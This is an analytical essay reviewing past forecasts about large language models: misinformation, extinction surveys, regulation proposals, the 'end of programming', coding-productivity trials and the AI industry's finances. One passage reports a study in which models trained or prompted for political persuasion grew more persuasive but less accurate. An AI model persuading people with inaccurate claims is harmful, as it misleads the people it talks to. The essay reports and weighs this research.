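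The economic argument is good, but Marcus had little evidence that it was already happening. He admitted he didn't know whether anyone had used an LLM for the Bialek sites, most of which dated from a year earlier. He had repeatedly asked Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, what share of the misinformation Meta removed came from LLMs. LeCun never answered, which Marcus took as a hint that there may well be a problem, but it could equally mean that Meta had no figures. By late 2025 Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, were examining a different prospect, that LLMs may one day replace search engines as the main way people access the web. In 2023 Marcus had thought it was too early to judge chat-style search.

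Denning worried more about people losing the ability to tell what is true than about search. In his September 2023 column, "The Smallness of Large Language Models", he listed about twenty feared dangers, from automated blackmail to accidental nuclear war, and called untrustworthy output the most troubling theme among them. He argued that communities depend on arrangements that let people trust one another's word, and that pervasive misinformation could erode those arrangements. Digital identity might help people tell humans from machines, but it would not stop humans from lying. In 2025 he returned to this fear, citing Hannah Arendt's warning that constant lying leads people to believe nothing.

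On this view, the damage could occur even if few people believed any particular falsehood, so a count of fake articles wouldn't show whether it had. Persuasion is easier to measure. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 LLMs discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people, and checked more than 466,000 of the models' claims. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and prompting up to 27%. The models persuaded largely by filling their replies with information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. These results support Denning and Marcus on what a determined propagandist could do. But the participants had agreed to a conversation, and the experiments don't show how many people encounter such a chatbot in ordinary life or how long they would listen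 to it.

### Extinction

Denning had much less patience with the fear that AI would wipe out humanity. In the 2023 column he examined a widely repeated claim from the 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extinction through failure to control AI. Citing Melanie Mitchell's check of the survey's website, he wrote that only 162 of 4,271 respondents had answered the question, so half came to 81 people.

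He was right about the 162 but misdescribed the 4,271, which is roughly how many researchers the organizers, AI Impacts, contacted. Only 738 replied, and the organizers put this question to a random subset of them, so the small number doesn't mean that thousands skipped it. For a random sample of 162, a figure of 50% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The response rate of about 17% is a better objection, because those who replied may have differed from those who didn't. The popular version of the claim also dropped part of the question, which asked about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

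A larger survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) by Katja Grace and colleagues, gave similar results. Between 38% and 51% of the 2,778 researchers who responded, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more. The response rate was again low, and researchers who build AI systems are not necessarily good at forecasting their effects, but the worry can no longer be attributed to only 81 people.

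Another of Denning's reasons was that he saw no evidence that LLMs could be sentient. He also argued that they can hold only a small fraction of human knowledge, because developers can train them only on recorded knowledge, and much of what people know is skill that nobody can write down. A description of how to do something doesn't give the reader the ability to do it. He compared this gap to one in mathematics, where there are countably many computer programs but uncountably many functions, so most functions have no program.

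The point about skill is good, but it doesn't bear much on extinction. A system that isn't sentient and doesn't know most of what people know could still be dangerous if it were good enough at a few things that matter, such as breaking into computers. The analogy with functions is weaker, because nothing shows that the things people do are among the functions no program can compute. Denning also thought humanity might more plausibly disappear through biology, as people upgrade themselves into something else, which may be true but doesn't make the risk from AI small.

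Marcus shared much of Denning's low opinion of LLMs but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. In spring 2023, his *Scientists, Governments, and Corporations Urgently Need to Work Together* supported Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who had just left Google and begun to speak openly about the dangers. Marcus and Hinton disagreed about whether neural networks understand anything, but they shared concerns about misinformation, misuse by bad actors, and the difficulty of controlling machines that behave unpredictably. Marcus found a machine that doesn't understand what it is doing alarming if companies connect it to everything. Denning's argument works best against the idea of a superintelligent LLM that knows everything, and it has little force against Marcus's worry.

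### What the writers asked for

Denning was impatient with talk of extinction, but he shared critics' wish that companies stop releasing these systems commercially until they met safety and ethical standards. That halt would still have allowed laboratories to train any system. Marcus endorsed the "pause letter" of March 2023, which asked for a six-month stop to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, though he had reservations about its details.

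Marcus also wanted a neutral, non-profit International Agency for AI. After testifying to the US Senate, he set out national rules in more detail in *Controlling AI* in June 2023 (Marcus, 2023). He asked governments to approve an AI for large-scale release only on proof that its benefits outweighed its risks, and to require independent outside audits afterwards. He also wanted labels on machine-made content, strong liability laws, and copyrighted material used in training data only if its owners opted in. He greatly feared regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. An approval process could make this worse, since large companies can afford the paperwork and small ones may not be able to. As a safeguard, Marcus wanted scientists, ethicists and civil society involved in making the rules.

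Most of these warnings were aimed at governments, but Moshe Vardi's July 2024 column, *Is Computing a Discipline in Crisis?*, addressed the computing profession. He started from the survey by Grace and colleagues, whose respondents also worried about false information, authoritarian control and inequality, and broadly agreed that research on reducing AI's risks deserved higher priority. He then searched for the word "risk" in the call for papers of NeurIPS 2024, one of the largest AI conferences, and found it only in a warning that papers breaking the rules "risk being removed without consideration". This is thin evidence, since a conference can publish papers on risk without asking for them by name, and Vardi acknowledged that NeurIPS had a code of ethics and a review process to go with it.

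Vardi argued that nobody was in a position to act for the whole field. Separate societies run the main AI conferences, and past attempts to unite two of them had failed. He wrote that ACM had let itself "lose" AI many years ago. Academic researchers were comfortable with ACM's code of ethics, which puts the public good first, but many of their colleagues in industry worked for companies that put profit first and had far more money, data and computing power. Vardi recalled Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, which dissolved in 2013, and asked one of the professional societies to take up its work by convening a field-wide discussion of AI's future.

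Vardi's request was modest compared with Denning's call for a halt or Marcus's for an agency, and by Vardi's own account of who holds the power, a discussion could not have bound the companies. One reader, a former member of the dissolved group, offered to help restart it. By November 2025, Vardi was writing about industry's dominance, shrinking federal research funds and the declining appeal of academic careers (*Computing Is Indeed a Discipline in Crisis*, 2025). ACM doesn't seem to have taken up the role he proposed, since Larus complained in July 2026 that he had not seen its name in the debates about AI's future.

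## What did its writers forecast for programming and the AI business, and were they right?

Eighteen months before Vardi asked whether computing was in crisis, Matt Welsh had told the magazine's readers that most of them were "dinosaurs waiting for the meteor to hit". Welsh, a former Harvard professor who had also worked at Google and Apple, wrote *The End of Programming* (2023) while running Fixie.ai, an AI software start-up. He made three separate claims:

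- AI will write the code, and people will at best supervise it.
- Trained models will replace most programs altogether. An engineer will give a huge model a few good examples of a task, and nobody will write a program for it.
- Computing will move beyond formal proof, because its basic unit will be a large model whose behavior nobody can work out in advance.

Welsh concluded that most of classical computer science would become irrelevant. Students would no longer learn to add a node to a binary tree, just as engineering students no longer learn to use a slide rule. He pointed out that early computer scientists probably expected all their successors to understand semiconductors, while today hardly anyone who writes software knows how a processor works. The analogy is weaker than it looks. Programmers can ignore the processor because it almost always executes their code correctly. If a model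 sometimes writes the wrong code, somebody still has to be able to read that code.

In an ACM talk that May, *Large language models and the end of programming*, Welsh gave computer science a lifespan of 1959–2030 and calculated the cost of replacing a programmer. He assumed that a programmer costs $1,200 a day and writes 100 lines. He said GPT-3 could write the same amount for 12 cents, at ten tokens a line and two cents per thousand tokens, though those figures give 2 cents. The calculation leaves out reading the existing code, testing, deciding what to build and checking the result. Welsh knew about some of this work, since his software team of the future still had a human product manager and a human code reviewer.

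### The replies

Daniel Yellin's *The Premature Obituary of Programming* (2023) appeared a month after Welsh's essay but was probably not a reply to it, since it came so soon and addressed sensational headlines in general. Yellin accepted that deep learning would solve many problems that people now solve by writing programs. But he expected its effect on programming to be incremental, and thought that models would need help from software engineering, symbolic reasoning and program synthesis (the automatic construction of a program from a specification). He was right that models would need help, as today's coding tools run compilers and tests alongside the model, but his forecast of an incremental effect was poor.

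Bertrand Meyer, a software engineering professor, answered Welsh by name in his blog post *AI Does Not Help Programmers* (2023). His strongest argument was that programs must be correct, whereas a marketing brochure can be almost right and still be useful. For example, a program that sells a customer's Microsoft shares when the customer asked to buy more is worse than no program.

Meyer tested GPT-4 on binary search, which finds a value in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range. He gave it a faulty version, and it correctly identified the bug. It then generated a fix he hadn't asked for, which contained a new bug. When he pointed this out, it responded with an apology and another fix.

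Binary search is easy to get wrong. Suppose a program is looking for 7 in the list 3, 7. The range runs from position 1 to position 2, and the midpoint, rounded down, is 1. The value there is too small, so the program moves the start of the range up. If it moves the start to the midpoint, the range stays the same and the program runs forever. The start has to move to the midpoint plus one. Testing may miss this mistake. A proof covers every list by showing that each step keeps the value inside the range, if it is in the list at all, and makes the range smaller. The first condition is called a loop invariant. Meyer wanted an assistant that could reliably reason this way.

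He acknowledged that he had used one tool, early in its development, and that such tools could help beginners and people who need a quick prototype. But his argument doesn't really support his title. Human programmers write bugs too, and companies cope by testing and reviewing code. An unreliable assistant is still worth having if correcting its work takes less time than doing the work without it.

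In January 2025 the magazine published Hans Hüttel's *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, an opinion piece in which he used computational complexity theory to argue that programming is unlikely to become obsolete. No procedure can decide, for every program and every specification, whether the program meets the specification. But that limit also applies to human programmers, so it can't show that people will keep the job.

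### Vibe coding and the trials

By 2025 the news pages were covering people who no longer read their code. John Delaney's *Catching the Vibe of Vibe Coding* traced the term to a February 2025 post by Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI. Karpathy pasted error messages back into the model without comment, and if that failed he asked for random changes until the error went away. Welsh, by then at Palantir, told Delaney that vibe coding was only a step towards machines that do not need programming. The publisher Tim O'Reilly disagreed with that forecast, because earlier tools that made programming easier had produced more programmers. Delaney quoted nobody who thought vibe coding was a bad idea, and one of the enthusiasts in his article worked for a company that makes a coding agent.

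Delaney's best evidence came from trials with about 5,000 developers at three companies. Those who used GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, completed over 25% more tasks. The increase was 27% to 39% for less experienced developers and 8% to 13% for senior ones.

The underlying paper, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025), is more cautious. The researchers counted pull requests, the proposed changes that programmers submit for review. The companies had offered Copilot to developers chosen at random, but many never tried it, so the researchers compared everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, and scaled up the difference to estimate the effect on actual users. For instance, if the group offered Copilot finished 10% more work and its adoption rate was 40 percentage points higher, the estimated effect of using the tool would be 10%/0.4,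 or 25%.

The weights below follow from the standard errors, because each result counts in proportion to 1/SE².

| Company | Change in pull requests | Standard error (SE) | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | +27% | 13 points | 64% |
| Accenture | +18% | 19 points | 30% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | +54% | 43 points | 6% |
| Combined | +26% | 10 points | |

Only the Microsoft result is statistically significant on its own, and the combined figure is compatible with a gain of anywhere from about 6% to 46%. Accenture abandoned another trial after laying off 42% of the participants, and including that trial lowers the average to 21%. Only Microsoft supplied data on experience, so the evidence that newer developers gained more comes from one company. Cui and colleagues studied Copilot as it was in 2022 and 2023, when it mostly completed lines of code, which is very different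 from vibe coding.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, got the opposite result. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 developers complete 246 tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. The developers took 19% longer when AI was allowed, although afterwards they believed it had saved them time. Both results can be right, because experts working on code they know well have the least to gain from suggestions. Cui and colleagues also found smaller gains among senior staff.

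The follow-up began in August 2025 with newer tools. METR (2026) reported that ten of the original developers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new recruits took 4% less, though the uncertainty range for each estimate includes zero. METR considered the data unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% said they kept some tasks out of the study because they might be randomly assigned to do them without AI. AI probably helped most with those tasks, so the true time saving was probably larger.

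### Welsh's claims in late 2026

Welsh was largely right that AI would write the code. Coding agents opened 110 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March, according to Rojas's *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (2026). At Google, AI generated 75% of new code by April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Neither figure covers all software, and a pull request can be trivial.

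Models can also complete longer tasks. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. That is impressive, but a model that fails half the time still needs its work checked. Models did worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

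Welsh underestimated how much supervision AI-written code would need. In a survey of 377 engineers and managers, 45% named review as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human ones. Almost half said their organizations had agents review the code those agents wrote. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, noted that the survey's sponsor sells AI code review, so it had a commercial interest in the finding about bottlenecks.

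Better evidence supports the same conclusion. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gains did not fully carry over into software output or employment. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. For example, if a change took six hours to write and four to review, an agent that halved the writing time but lengthened the review to five hours would cut the total from ten hours to eight, a saving of only 20%.

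This may also help explain an odd survey result from Atlassian, a maker of software for development teams. The share of developers who said AI saved them ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). Alternatively, developers may have forgotten how long the work used to take. METR's first trial is a good reason to distrust such estimates in either direction.

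The effect on jobs is less clear. Chen and Stratton's results don't suggest that firms have replaced programmers in proportion to the gains in coding. But Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford found in US payroll data that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, while older developers did much better. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the fall. It still counts against O'Reilly's claim that the programmers at risk were those who resisted the new tools, not junior and mid-level ones. Beginners had the largest productivity gains, but firms may still hire fewer of them if a tool does much of the work they used to do.

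Welsh's claim that models would replace programs altogether has mostly not come true. He was right about some tasks, such as summarizing articles. Nobody could write a conventional program for that, as he told Delaney, and people now use models for it every day. But the many pull requests are changes to ordinary programs. A program takes little computing power to run and usually gives the same answer to the same input, which matters for payroll or share orders. Even the Fixie demonstration in Welsh's talk used a short Python function to fetch stock prices, because the model alone could not supply the current price.

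Welsh's claim about proof holds for the models themselves, since nobody can prove that a large language model will answer truthfully. But as long as models write conventional code, people can analyze that code and prove things about it. In February 2026 Leonardo de Moura, who created the proof language Lean, reported that a colleague had used Claude to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean. The result included a machine-checked proof that decompressing compressed data returns the original. Meyer had expected something like this in 2023, when he wrote that serious use of AI in programming would have to bring a "wonderful renaissance" of formal specification and verification. Formal verification is still a small part of software development. A proof also shows only that a program meets its specification, so someone has to write down what the program should do, and that takes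 much of the knowledge Welsh thought would become irrelevant.

### Marcus's dud

Marcus expected programmers to keep using generative AI because they are trained to catch its errors, but he doubted that they would be enough to support the industry. In his August 2023 post on the magazine's blog, *What If Generative AI Turned Out to be a Dud?*, he argued that if hallucinations persisted, most other customers would become discouraged and revenue would disappoint. In that case, the technology would not change the world as expected, and governments that had built policy around it would have made a mistake.

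Hallucinations have persisted, as the previous section showed, but customers have not given up on the technology. Marcus wrote that the whole field's revenue was rumored to be a few hundred million dollars. CNBC reported in February 2026 that OpenAI alone had taken in $13.1 billion in 2025 and that ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. In the same month, Anthropic said that its revenue was running at $14 billion a year, including $2.5 billion from its coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic has since gone public in what Newsroom America called a blockbuster offering.

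Marcus underestimated how much error customers would tolerate. They can check some answers and accept some risk on others, so a tool can be worth paying for even if they can't trust it blindly. He also underestimated coding, which he had dismissed as too small a market to sustain the valuations. The "fairly swift end" to the field that he thought possible at the valuations of 2023 did not happen. But he never said flatly that the industry would fail, and his doubt that it would reach a trillion dollars a year has not been refuted. The OpenAI and Anthropic figures together come to less than 3% of that.

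Despite its commercial success, the industry may not be financially sound. CNBC reported that OpenAI spent about $8 billion more cash than it took in during 2025 and planned to spend about $600 billion on computing by 2030. Other companies are borrowing to build computing capacity for it. Oracle, which has a very large contract to supply OpenAI with computing power, said in February 2026 that it would raise $45 billion to $50 billion that year through debt and new shares. Oracle will still have to repay its debt if OpenAI's growth slows, so Marcus could be right about a crash even if he is wrong about demand.

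Marcus's argument was weakest where it moved from doubts about revenue to conclusions about policy. He feared that the United States was risking needless conflict with China by restricting exports of advanced chips, and delaying consumer protection, for the sake of a technology that might disappoint. But a government may care about chips for military reasons even if chatbots never make a profit. The case for protecting consumers from false information or misuse of their data doesn't depend on the technology failing either, and if anything is stronger when hundreds of millions of people use it.

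### Haigh's history of disappointment

Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, thought the history of AI gave reason to doubt both the technology and the investment in it. His February 2025 column, *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, was the fifth in a series on that history. Disappointment was the main theme of the history until the 2010s, as methods that worked on small laboratory problems failed on real ones. Cyc, the most ambitious project of the 1980s, mostly showed the limits of hand-coded knowledge, and IBM lost billions trying to turn Watson, its quiz-show champion, into a healthcare business.

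Haigh suspected that chatbots were another case of this. He tried ChatGPT on six altered versions of the Monty Hall problem, a probability puzzle in which a contestant does better by switching doors. In his versions switching didn't help, and in one it meant choosing an open door with a goat behind it. ChatGPT recommended switching every time. This was a fair test of the model he used, but as with Kambhampati's early tests, we can learn little from it about the models of late 2026.

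His own comparison of the two eras also weakens the parallel. He wrote that twentieth-century AI was rarely applied outside the laboratory, while today's is widely used on the big technology platforms. He added that the surprises began to come "on the upside" in the 2010s. The record of the earlier methods is therefore poor evidence about one that now writes much of Google's code.

The history of investment is a better guide, because it shows that investors can lose even when a technology succeeds. Haigh wrote that investors would "surely be disappointed" even if generative AI lived up to the hype, since investors in the hottest areas always are. Railroads transformed the United States, but overexcited European investors paid for far too many of them, and J.P. Morgan made his fortune by buying the struggling lines cheaply. "Surely" and "always" are too strong for a conclusion based on a handful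 of cases that people remember because they ended badly. Haigh also gave no date, so a few more good years would not prove him wrong.

Cisco, his other example, sold the networking equipment behind the internet boom and was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. Its sales and profits later exceeded their 2000 levels, but its share price did not pass its March 2000 peak until December 2025.
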